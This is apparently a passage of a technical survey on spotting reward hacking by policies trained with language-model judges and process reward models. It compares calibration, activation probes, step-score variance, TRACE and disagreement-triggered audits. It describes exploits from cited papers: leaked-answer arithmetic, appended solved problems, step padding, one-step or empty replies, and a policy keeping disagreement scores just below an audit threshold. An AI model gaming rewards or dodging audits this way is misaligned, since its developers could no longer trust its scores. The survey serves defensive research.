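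Both judges therefore ranked answers well, and they erred by scoring too low on average, which is less harmful than scoring too high. The average reward stayed below true accuracy throughout, by 4 to 6 points for the company's judge and 9 to 13 for the ordinary one. One likely cause is that only 36% of the answers used to fit the correction were right, while the policy was right much more often.

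The error reversed when a policy was trained only on problems it usually failed. The company's judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A correction fitted to one mix of right and wrong answers may not hold for another. The mix changes as a reward hack spreads, so a probability of 0.9 can become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Recalibrating would make the probabilities match how often accepted answers are correct, which would help a developer choose a threshold and estimate how many accepted answers are wrong. It wouldn't improve the trigger's ranking. When $a$ is positive, the correction formula preserves the order of the accepted answers, so the AUC among them stays the same, and a hacked answer that got a higher probability than an honest one would still have the higher probability.

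Confident mistakes can be common even when nobody has optimized against the judge. On 1,024 programming answers from other models, the company's judge gave 487 an uncorrected probability above 0.9. Only 74% of those were correct, so about 127 of the roughly 410 wrong answers were above 0.9. A developer who checked only the answers at or below 0.9 would catch 69% of the wrong answers but also check 41% of the correct ones. The 69% overstates the benefit of these checks, since the judge had already rejected some of the wrong answers. On mathematics, only about 17 of 655 wrong answers were above 0.9. The paper suggests that a judge can't predict when a hidden test will fail if it reads code without running it.

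The policy trained with the company's judge scored 76.8% on a mathematics test, up from 72.2%, and the one trained with the ordinary judge scored 75.5%. This 1.3-point difference is within the paper's margin of error. The paper found no reward hacking in these runs. They therefore show that a judge can stay fairly well calibrated while a policy learns, but not whether it would stay calibrated once a policy learned to fool it. Each reward was tested in only one run, with a judge much larger than the policy.

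### Reading reliability from inside the judge

A judge's internal activations may carry information about its mistakes that its verdict probability doesn't. The VERA method of Xu, Razak and colleagues starts with verdicts already known to be right or wrong. For each possible verdict $c$, it averages the judge's activations $h$ just before the verdict, separately for right and wrong cases, and takes the difference:

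$$v_c = \bar{h}_{c,\,\text{right}} - \bar{h}_{c,\,\text{wrong}}$$

For a new answer, the reliability score is the cosine similarity between the judge's activations and $v_c$, the vector for the verdict the judge gives. A high score means the activations resemble those behind earlier correct verdicts. Without a separate vector for each verdict, the method might mostly learn the difference between "accept" and "reject".

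Xu, Razak and colleagues tested this on the chatbot comparisons and on a private auditing task at Amazon. The table gives the AUC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Task | Judge | Verdict probability | VERA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot comparisons | Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Chatbot comparisons | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chatbot comparisons | Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.74 |
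| Chatbot comparisons | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Private auditing | Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Private auditing | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Private auditing | Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Private auditing | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The activations clearly help with an off-the-shelf judge, but fine-tuning the judge on labelled judgments makes its verdict probability about as informative as the activations. VERA also needs labelled judgments, so a developer with enough of them could fine-tune the judge and use the verdict probability, which is simpler.

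A signal with an AUC of 0.73 would still make a weak trigger. If the scores for right and wrong verdicts follow normal curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of right verdicts catches only about 22% of wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.87, it catches about 48%. These figures are for the judge's ordinary mistakes, and a policy in training could learn to cause mistakes that are harder to detect.

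Further training of the judges also used the reliability scores, giving more weight to verdicts that seemed unreliable. The 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, rose to 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative training method. The 8-billion-parameter judge barely improved on another test. The method changed several parts of training at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of the reliability scores.

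Two other experiments used activations to look for hacked answers. The Auditor built by Beigi and colleagues learned from examples of hacking and did much worse on kinds of hacking it hadn't been trained on. *U-Space* (2026) compared 100 pairs of genuine and hacked answers to the same tasks, some of which tried to influence the judge by addressing it directly. It translated the average difference in activations into words, which included "ironic" and "bizarre" for one model and "joke" and "fake" for another. This suggests that a model's activations can reflect something odd about a blatant attempt to cheat, but the verdict probability might not fall, and subtler exploits might not have the same effect on activations.

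### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The best evidence for acting on uncertainty comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They used a fast reward model to compare pairs of answers and sent the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate judge.

Their measure of uncertainty is different from judge probability. A comparison can be uncertain because the two answers are about equally good, or because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A stronger judge can't do much about the first problem but may solve the second. The method therefore measures unfamiliarity:

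$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the pair, computed from the reward model's activations, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that makes $u$ small for pairs resembling the training data. Two equally good answers to a familiar question have a low $u$, so the reward model keeps them. A trigger based on judge probability would flag them because the verdict is close to even.

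As a comparison, Xu, Lu and colleagues sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random. Accuracy on two tests of reward models was:

| Test | Share sent | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench when no pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 92.3% and 88.1% when every pair was sent. Sending only the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench pairs gave 38% of that improvement. On the harder RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 10.7% gave only 18%, so most of the reward model's mistakes were in pairs it treated as familiar. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, which slightly reduces the time saved.

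The advantage was less clear in training. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each, and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions. Without the stronger judge, the win rate was 28.1%. When uncertainty determined which comparisons went to the stronger judge, sending 6.6% of them gave 28.9%, and sending 18.3% gave 29.8%. Choosing similar numbers at random gave 26.5% and 28.5%. The stronger judge shouldn't make training worse, so the drop to 26.5% suggests that differences of one or two points could be noise. On another test, MT-Bench, random selection did slightly better than selection by uncertainty at the smallest share and worse at the larger ones.

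None of these experiments measured reward hacking, but unfamiliarity could still be a better warning of it than judge probability. If a policy suddenly adopts a strange format, its answers move away from the reward model's training data, even if the reward model confidently prefers them. But a policy could also exploit a familiar feature, such as length, without producing unusual answers, and real improvement can produce unfamiliar answers too. A prompted judge has no training set of graded pairs from which to measure distance, so a developer would need a set of ordinary answers for comparison.

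### Answer likelihood

Answer likelihood measures how predictable an answer's wording is, rather than the verdict on it. It has to be averaged per token because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. If the average log-probability is −0.5, the perplexity is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. If it is −2, the perplexity is about 7.4 and the text is much less predictable.

The evidence that this can detect reward hacking is indirect. Judges prefer low-perplexity text, so unusually predictable answers are suspect, but hacking can also produce unpredictable text, such as the arbitrary numbers in the "python" experiment. Flagging only very low or only very high perplexity would therefore miss some exploits, while flagging both would also catch honest answers that are formulaic or unusually inventive.

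A policy can also learn to hack likelihood if it is part of the reward. *Know When to Explore* (2025) used a policy's certainty in its own answers as part of the training signal and found in early experiments that this signal was prone to reward hacking. To stop the policy from producing extreme probabilities, the paper rescaled certainty within each group of answers. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) warns that when training rewards answers that many of a policy's samples agree on, the agreement may come from a repeated bias, so training can reinforce an answer that is confident and wrong. Both papers concern the policy's probabilities rather than the judge's, but both give reason not to treat high likelihood as a sign of quality.

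The most encouraging result is that the $\Delta$ measure of Mahmoud and colleagues peaked close to where answer quality did. But $\Delta$ uses the policy's likelihoods and describes a whole run, so this doesn't show that the judge's likelihood for a single answer can identify that answer as hacked.

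## Variance across reasoning steps: what hacked step scores look like

A judge's score and its probability rate a whole answer. Step scores can show which part of an answer is weak, so they might expose a policy that reaches a rewarded result through faulty reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe such a policy in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They put the correct result in each mathematics prompt, disguised as a problem ID, and rewarded the policy for correct results. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. The policy's reasoning ended with the claim that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer to the problem, and the policy had apparently changed its arithmetic to reach the leaked number. A judge that checked only the result would give full marks, but a step grader that checked the arithmetic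 would score that step far below the rest.

Within-answer variance should detect cases like this, but it works as a trigger only if it is higher for hacked answers than for honest ones, and most known exploits of step-level rewards seem to lower it. The papers that describe these exploits don't report the variance of step scores, so the effects given below are predictions from how each exploit works, except where a paper prints the step scores needed to calculate the variance.

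### Padding lowers the variance

If an answer's steps have only two different scores, the variance is

$$v = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with the lower score and $d$ is the gap between the two scores. The table uses this formula to compare an honest answer that has one slip with a bad answer that has three weak steps and a growing number of easy, high-scoring ones. The scores are invented.

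| Answer | Mean | Variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one slip (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.725 | 0.092 | 0.2 |
| Three weak steps at 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The same with 3 easy steps at 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.106 | 0.3 |
| The same with 7 easy steps | 0.755 | 0.089 | 0.3 |
| The same with 27 easy steps | 0.885 | 0.038 | 0.3 |

Padding the bad answer with easy steps first raises the variance of its step scores, then lowers it. A threshold of 0.09 flags the honest answer but misses the bad one once it has seven easy steps. Any threshold low enough to catch the bad answer with 27 easy steps also flags the honest answer.

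The mean is no better, since padding raises it. Padding doesn't change the lowest score, but here the honest answer has the lower one, so it would be flagged first. Padding also doesn't change the number of steps that score below, say, 0.5. This count separates the two answers, because the honest one has one such step and the bad one has three. A developer could also multiply the variance by the number of steps, which gives 0.37 for the honest answer, 0.89 for the bad answer with seven easy steps and 1.14 with 27. This separates the examples, but it would also tend to flag long honest solutions, which have more opportunities for slips.

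Many step graders only mark steps as correct (1) or incorrect (0). If $m$ is the share of an answer's steps marked correct, the variance of its step scores is $m(1-m)$, which adds no information to $m$. An answer with 70% of its steps marked correct has the same variance, 0.21, as one with 30%. A developer using such a grader would do better to use $m$ directly.

### Honest answers are often uneven

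*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a check of 1,000 solutions, in which 194 of the 388 with a correct result contained at least one wrong step. A trigger that flagged every solution with both right and wrong steps could therefore flag half of the honest answers that earn a reward. At that rate, if 2% of rewarded answers were hacked and the trigger caught them all, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

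Raising the threshold wouldn't help much. The 194 flawed solutions averaged 4.7 steps, of which 1.8 were wrong. An answer with that share of wrong steps has a variance of about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Step quality also changes during training. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, 60.8% of the untrained model's steps were correct. This rose to 80.8% after training on ordinary rubric rewards and to 85.2% after training on step-wise rewards. Among solutions with correct results, 2 of 12 contained a wrong step after ordinary rubric training, and none of 14 did after step-wise training. These samples are small, but they suggest that variance can fall because the policy is improving, so a fall alone does not indicate hacking.

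Errors by the step grader also add variance to the step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained process reward models without an answer key. They had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on each step, and trained a smaller model on the results. They also labelled 788 steps in 75 solutions by hand. A single check agreed with their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote agreed on 89%.

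If these error rates apply to correct steps and errors are independent, a flawless ten-step answer would have at least one step marked incorrect about 94% of the time with a single check and 69% with voting. Errors probably cluster in difficult solutions, which would lower both figures, but many flawless answers would still get uneven step scores.

The gain from voting suggests that noise caused many of the single check's errors. Noise would matter less in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*, where the judge's repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983.

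### Appending, multiplying and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues used their process reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The best of these models wrote an explanation for each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. With safeguards, the resulting policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded using an answer key. The policy found three exploits when it was trained without the safeguards.

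#### A solved problem after a failed one

In the simplest arrangement, the reward was the final verdict. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward reached its maximum within 50–100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

In the published example, the problem is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy correctly calculates a walking speed of 2.5 km/h but gives 2.5 as its answer instead of the correct 204 minutes. It then multiplies a matrix by a number twice and receives a reward of 1.

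Rahman and colleagues say that the grader evaluated the appended problem instead of the real one. If so, it would mark most steps correct, and the variance would be close to zero. The variance would rise if the grader instead marked mistakes in the failed attempt and accepted the appended solution. In the example, however, the steps printed from the first attempt are also correct. The policy stopped before answering the question, which a grader looking for a faulty step can miss. The appended matrix problem also comes after the final answer and outside the tags that mark steps, so a program that collected scores only from tagged steps would skip it.

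A format rule stopped this exploit. A response could earn a reward only if it contained exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

#### More steps than the solution needs

Rahman and colleagues also tried including the step marks in the reward:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct, and $y$ is 1 if the grader accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. An accepted solution with three wrong steps out of ten scores 0.88. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises the score to 0.96 and lowers the variance across steps from 0.21 to 0.09.

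The policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with lines such as "This simplifies to b + 7" counting as separate steps. Both solutions reached the correct result, so a padded solution can still be correct. But this reward produced the lowest test accuracy of the four step-based schemes.

A different scheme reinforced correct steps only in solutions that did better than their group's average, and discouraged wrong steps only in those that did worse. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer throughout training. Rahman and colleagues report that the grader performed poorly on the long solutions and marked few steps as incorrect. They give no variance, but it must be close to zero if a grader marks almost every step correct, so low variance can mean that the grader is no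 longer detecting errors.

#### A whole solution in one step

A third scheme, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, gave each step a reward of $1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps. It then subtracted the average step reward $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and added up the results from each step to the end. For the first step of a fully correct solution, this gives

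$$\frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets $0.9/\sigma$ and a ten-step solution gets 0. The policy learned to put its whole solution inside a single step tag.

When an answer has only one step, the formula used here gives a variance of zero, and the version that divides by $n-1$ is undefined. A trigger based on high variance would never fire on such an answer, so a developer would need a separate rule for answers with very few steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* reports a similar collapse after removing the comparison of each score with those of the corresponding steps in other answers. The policy ended up writing one step, and its average accuracy was 56.8% instead of 72.5%.

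### Planning without solving

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found related exploits with a process reward model trained on human step labels. It traces one to the usual way of assigning credit, which credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

They illustrate this with an answer in which the policy spends three steps thinking about the problem and six steps solving it. The paper's running totals imply that the nine step scores were:

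| Part of the answer | Step scores |
|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 |
| Solving | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 |

The first step gets a credit of 2.54, the sum of all nine scores, while the last gets −0.32. Training therefore makes the thinking steps more likely and most of the solving steps less likely. Eventually the policy writes only plans. In another published example, it lists seven steps for evaluating a trigonometric expression, including "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", without computing anything.

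The exploit would lower the variance of these scores. If the scale runs from −1 to 1 and is converted to 0 to 1, the variance is about 0.11 for the full answer and about 0.003 for the three thinking steps alone. A variance trigger would therefore be more likely to flag the failed attempt to solve the problem than the answer that doesn't attempt it. This calculation covers only one answer. It also assumes that the thinking steps would keep their scores, which is plausible because the exploit works only when such steps score well.

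Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get none. Training collapsed at step 25 with the sum but stayed stable for more than 200 steps with the minimum. The best checkpoint trained with the minimum averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained with an answer key.

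Even so, hacking began at around step 270. Answer accuracy fell sharply while the step-based reward rose, because the policy had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text before it, so its score for a polite remark can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in every run that relied only on the process reward model. Supplying an answer key for a tenth of the problems prevented the hacking in their main run and raised the benchmark average to 53.3%.

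They also found one-step answers when they subtracted an average that penalized longer solutions. The program that divided answers into steps looked for blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them. One such answer responds to a problem about finding the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It correctly explains that the median is also the height, but then places two sides at right angles and gets $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of 30. If the answer had contained blank lines, a grader could have scored the explanation and the faulty construction separately. Dividing answers by sentence or by length would make this exploit harder, because the policy couldn't prevent a split just by changing its layout.

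*Reward Under Attack* shows how far step rewards and accuracy can diverge in ordinary training. It reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with two process reward models. When the reward was the last step's score, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. When the reward was the lowest step score, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning rewards by solving them.

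This also makes the lowest score a risky trigger. Padding doesn't change it, but a policy can keep it high by making no claims that could be wrong. The table lists each exploit's predicted effect on variance and a simpler sign that a developer could check.

| Exploit | Predicted variance | Simpler sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty step towards a leaked result | Rises | A very low step score |
| Solved problem appended to a failed one | Near zero if the grader follows the appended problem, otherwise probably rises | Text after the final answer |
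| Steps multiplied | Falls once most steps are marked correct | Growing number of steps |
| Whole solution in one step | Zero or undefined | Only one step |
| Planning without solving | Falls | No final result |
| Polite or empty reply | Zero or undefined | Very short answer |

All the simpler signs except the low step score come from the text alone, so they need no step grader, but they have limits. Cheng and colleagues measured repetition by how much text recurred within an answer. In one run that combined step scores with an answer key, long, repetitive answers with correct results appeared at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Withholding the reward from such answers didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words. A developer who checked the run every 20 training steps could have missed the whole transition.

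*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* measured another kind of repetition, in which the policy keeps correcting and restarting its work. It classed answers as looping if they had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated step headings or duplicated more than a tenth of their paragraphs. After training on ordinary rubric rewards, 48.1% of 960 AIME 2025 answers looped. Of the looping answers, 24.2% were correct, compared with 53.4% of the others. Flagging every looping answer would therefore catch about 60% of the wrong answers but also wrongly flag about 30% of the correct ones.

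The paper attributes the looping to reward hacking, but 56.8% of the untrained model's answers also looped by this definition. Visible self-correction did increase, from an average of 0.9 phrases per answer to 25.4. A developer running similar training would learn more from that count than from the overall looping rate.

### Low scores and uncertain scores

A low step score can mean that the grader found a mistake or that it was uncertain how to score the step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* separates these two cases. Its training data comes from continuing a partial solution 16 times and counting how many continuations reach the correct result. An ordinary process reward model learns to predict the fraction that succeeded. If 8 of 16 succeed, its target is 0.5, although another 16 attempts might give 5 or 11 successes.

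The paper's model instead predicts a probability distribution for the true chance of success. The mean of the distribution, $\mu$, is the step score, and a second number, $\kappa$, describes how concentrated the distribution is around that score. The model's uncertainty is the standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

A score of 0.2 with $\kappa = 99$ has an uncertainty of 0.04, so the model is confident that the solution is unlikely to succeed. The same score with $\kappa = 3$ has an uncertainty of 0.2. When a prediction is far from the observed count, training penalizes it more heavily if it is confident, which pushes the model to lower $\kappa$ on steps it can't predict well.

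Ordinary variance gives both scores of 0.2 the same weight. A developer with access to $\kappa$ could exclude the most uncertain steps from the variance or give them less weight. This should remove some false alarms, but a policy might then learn to write steps that are hard to grade.

Some evidence suggests that $\kappa$ adds useful information. When the paper's model chose the best of 16 answers, average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the underlying model. Another experiment used uncertainty to decide which partial solutions to continue. Replacing the learned uncertainty with a value calculated from an ordinary model's score alone lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, for instance from 26.0% to 22.4% on MathVision. However, the new model was at most about 1.2 points better at finding wrong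 steps, and slightly worse with one underlying model. None of these experiments trained a policy on the scores, so they don't show whether the reliability estimates would remain accurate under reward hacking.

The scores in this paper also differ from marks for individual steps, because each one estimates whether the solution will succeed from that point. A flawless solution to a hard problem may score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 as it nears the result, which gives a variance of 0.064 even though no step is wrong. An early mistake that the policy never corrects might give scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.092, the same as the honest answer with one slip. The order of the scores distinguishes these cases, but variance does not depend on order. A developer could look for a large drop with no later recovery, although that would also pick out ordinary failures.

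### How early an answer earns its reward

Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE, a detector that uses the order of the reasoning without grading its steps. It is based on the idea that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the task. A policy that has found the answer in the prompt can give that answer immediately, however much reasoning it writes afterwards.

TRACE cuts off the reasoning at several points, forces the policy to answer at each one, and measures the reward. In mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and averages their rewards. If $R(x)$ is the average reward after the first fraction $x$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

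$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(x)\,dx$$

The TRACE score is a different area from the AUC used elsewhere, which measures how well a detector separates two groups. As an invented example, suppose the reasoning is cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. An honest answer with average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at those cuts has a TRACE score of about 0.28. A hacked answer with average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a score of about 0.98.

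The threshold is the policy's average TRACE score before training, when Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume it isn't hacking. In the training runs they plot, the score rose sharply once a policy began to exploit a flaw and stayed low for a policy trained without one. Reasoning length changed in much the same way in both runs, so it didn't help detect the hacking.

They planted four flaws:

- **Mathematics:** the prompt contained the correct result, or the reward program accepted any negative number.
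- **Programming:** the prompt contained a solution, or the reward program accepted any code containing the word "else".

The TRACE paper identified which rewarded answers were hacked by replacing the leaked result with a wrong one to see whether the policy still succeeded, or by regrading the answer using a grader without the flaw. It compared TRACE with a language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. In one test, a policy trained with leaked answers then received prompts with and without leaks.

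| Task | TRACE, F1 | Model reading the reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. It doesn't give the false-positive rate, and how good a given score is depends on how common hacking is. If half of the test answers were hacked, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. TRACE's result in mathematics is therefore impressive, but its result in programming mainly shows how badly the other detector did.

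In mathematics, the model that read the reasoning relied mostly on logical errors, such as the false product in the book problem. A step grader could find the same errors, so variance across step scores might work moderately well there. In programming, the policy wrote plausible explanations for solutions it had copied, which left few errors to find. When the reward program accepted negative numbers, the policy kept its reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the result, so at most one step would look wrong. TRACE still detected this because the policy also gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut short.

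Padding would affect the TRACE score differently from how it affects variance. If the policy has settled the answer after 3 of 30 steps, its reward is available for the last 90% of the reasoning and the TRACE score is high. But if padding is spread evenly through a real solution, as in the 39-step example from Rahman and colleagues, the reward still becomes available only near the end, so TRACE would not detect the padding.

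TRACE can't be used if the policy writes no reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues left their smallest model out of the test with the word "else" because it had learned to skip its reasoning entirely. One-step and empty answers from a policy trained on step scores would cause the same problem. An honest policy can also answer an easy problem correctly from the start, so a high TRACE score is more suspicious on a hard problem than on an easy one.

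These four flaws were in prompts or reward programs. Applying TRACE to a language-model judge raises another problem. A policy that earns its reward through headers or self-praise could do so without any reasoning, so its TRACE score should be high. But a capable policy may also write a good essay or give sound medical advice without much reasoning. Early reward is a sign of cheating only when the task requires work that the policy hasn't yet done.

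TRACE also needs many extra grades. With ten cuts and five answers at each cut, checking one original answer takes 50 grades, so checking all 256 original answers in a training step would take 12,800. A developer using a language model as the judge could probably run TRACE only on a small sample or on answers that a simpler trigger had already flagged.

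## Disagreement between judges as a reason to audit

A careful check such as TRACE takes too many grades to run on every answer, so a developer has to choose which answers to check. One option is to have a second judge grade the same answers and to audit those that the training judge scores much higher. The earlier decomposition of a score into quality, bias and noise shows why this could work. Subtracting the second judge's score from the training judge's gives

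$$J_1 - J_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

Taking the difference between two judges' scores cancels out true quality, so an excellent answer doesn't trigger an audit just because its score is high. It also cancels out any bias the judges share, so the trigger works only if they make different mistakes. The scores must also be on a common scale, since one judge may just be stricter.

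### Random audits and audits triggered by disagreement

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared this trigger with random audits. The policy, based on Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 600 steps with 512 answers per step. Its reward came from a learned reward model built on the same base model. Disagreement was measured between that reward model and a second one, built on Llama 3.2 and about equally accurate. Audits used the average of two stronger reward models as the reference.

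When an answer was audited, the reference score replaced its training score, minus a penalty if the training score had been far too high. Random auditing gave every answer the same chance of being audited. Targeted auditing selected an answer whenever the Qwen reward model's score exceeded the Llama reward model's score by more than a fixed threshold. This rule would have flagged 5% of answers before training.

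Because training used the reference score, that score was no longer a neutral measure of the result. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore had two Gemma 4 judges compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Answers audited | Share audited | Win rate over starting policy | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% | 1.67 |
| At random | 2% | 67.2% | 1.72 |
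| At random | 5% | 70.9% | 1.71 |
| At random | 20% | 71.4% | 1.90 |
| By disagreement | 8.2% | 73.1% | 1.67 |
| All | 100% | 75.7% | 2.24 |

In the random conditions, fines were larger where audits were rarer, so the expected fine stayed constant. A tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of that gain came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%, but the shape of the curve is uncertain because each condition had only three runs.

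Part of the effect probably comes from noise in the fines. When audits are rare and fines are large, a few fined answers dominate each update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% of answers audited and −7.5 with 20%. The result is good evidence against rare audits with severe fines, but it doesn't show how much auditing more answers helps on its own.

The comparison between random and targeted audits is less clear. The targeted rule beat random audits at a 5% rate by 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3. It also used more audits, because its audit rate rose from 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed and the two reward models disagreed more. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.28 points with random audits and 0.26 with targeted ones, so Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that the two are equally efficient.

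That calculation puts the targeted rule at a disadvantage, because each additional audit adds less. By the same measure, random audits at 20% gained only about 0.08 points per thousand. Interpolating between the results at 5% and 20% gives random audits a win rate of about 71% at an audit rate of 8.2%, two points below the targeted rule. However, the targeted rule kept the fine intended for a 5% audit rate while auditing more answers, so its policy faced more pressure from fines.

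The reference scores rank the policies differently. The policy with targeted audits ended at 1.67, the same as the policy with none, even though training on the reference should have favoured the audited policy. Targeted audits did reduce unearned reward. Without audits, 41% of the gain in training reward had no matching gain in the reference score, compared with 5% under targeted audits. Whether the answers also improved depends on which grader is right.

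### Answers just below the threshold

A policy can learn to keep its disagreement scores just below a fixed threshold. Economists test for similar behaviour in tax records by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Wang, Du and colleagues applied the same test to disagreement scores.

They counted how many training answers after step 100 scored in each narrow band around the threshold. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside a window just below the threshold and used it to predict the number of answers inside the window. Under targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more answers than predicted (95% interval 0.1 to 7.5). Under random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1% (−1.1 to 1.3).

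This is weak evidence of avoidance. The difference between the two conditions was 3.6 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, and the excess depends on the fitted curve. The effect, if real, was small. Large-scale avoidance would have lowered the audit rate, but the rate rose, so any avoidance stayed close to the threshold. Longer training might strengthen it. A developer could make avoidance harder by letting the chance of an audit rise gradually with disagreement, so that there is no fixed threshold to stay below.

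### Auditing where a wrong pass counts most

Disagreement between judges indicates how likely an answer is to be overrated, but not how much the mistake would damage the policy. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead chose which answers to audit based on that damage. They trained policies on programming and arithmetic tasks with an easy-to-run test that the policies could cheat. They could run a stronger test only a limited number of times.

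The damage depends on how many other answers in the group pass. Suppose $k$ of $K$ answers pass and receive a reward of $a$, while the others receive $b$. The group's average is $b + \frac{k}{K}(a-b)$, so each pass lies above it by

$$\frac{K-k}{K}(a-b)$$

The group's standard deviation, calculated with $K-1$ in the denominator, is

$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{k(K-k)}{K(K-1)}}$$

GRPO divides the distance from the average by the standard deviation. The rewards $a$ and $b$ cancel, and the advantage of a pass is

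$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-k)(K-1)}{Kk}}$$

This formula generalizes the one used earlier for groups of eight. With $K = 8$, the advantage is 2.47 for a single pass, 0.94 for each of four passes, and 0 when all eight pass.

Suppose a developer can run only eight audits and every pass is a hack. Auditing eight groups with one pass each covers a total advantage of 19.8, compared with 7.5 for two groups with four passes each and zero for one group with eight passes. If hacks make up at least as large a share of passes in low-pass groups as in other groups, the low-pass groups are the best ones to audit.

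Li, Wang and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked a set share of all passes. For comparison, they audited the same share of passes, taking groups in random order. In both cases, a caught hack received a lower reward than an ordinary failure. Without this penalty, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes was no better than random order.

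Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a policy that already hacked in about a quarter of its answers. The LeetCode programming runs used three seeds and a budget of 33% of passes. The table shows the share of hacked answers in the last ten steps.

| Audits in the LeetCode runs | Hacked answers |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% |
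| Groups with fewest passes first | Near zero |

Low-pass audits also found more hacks per check. Over the first five steps, when the policies were still similar, their precision was 55–63%, compared with 44–46% for groups in random order. They also used only 53% as many checks over the run, because the budget was a share of passes and passes became rarer as hacking stopped.

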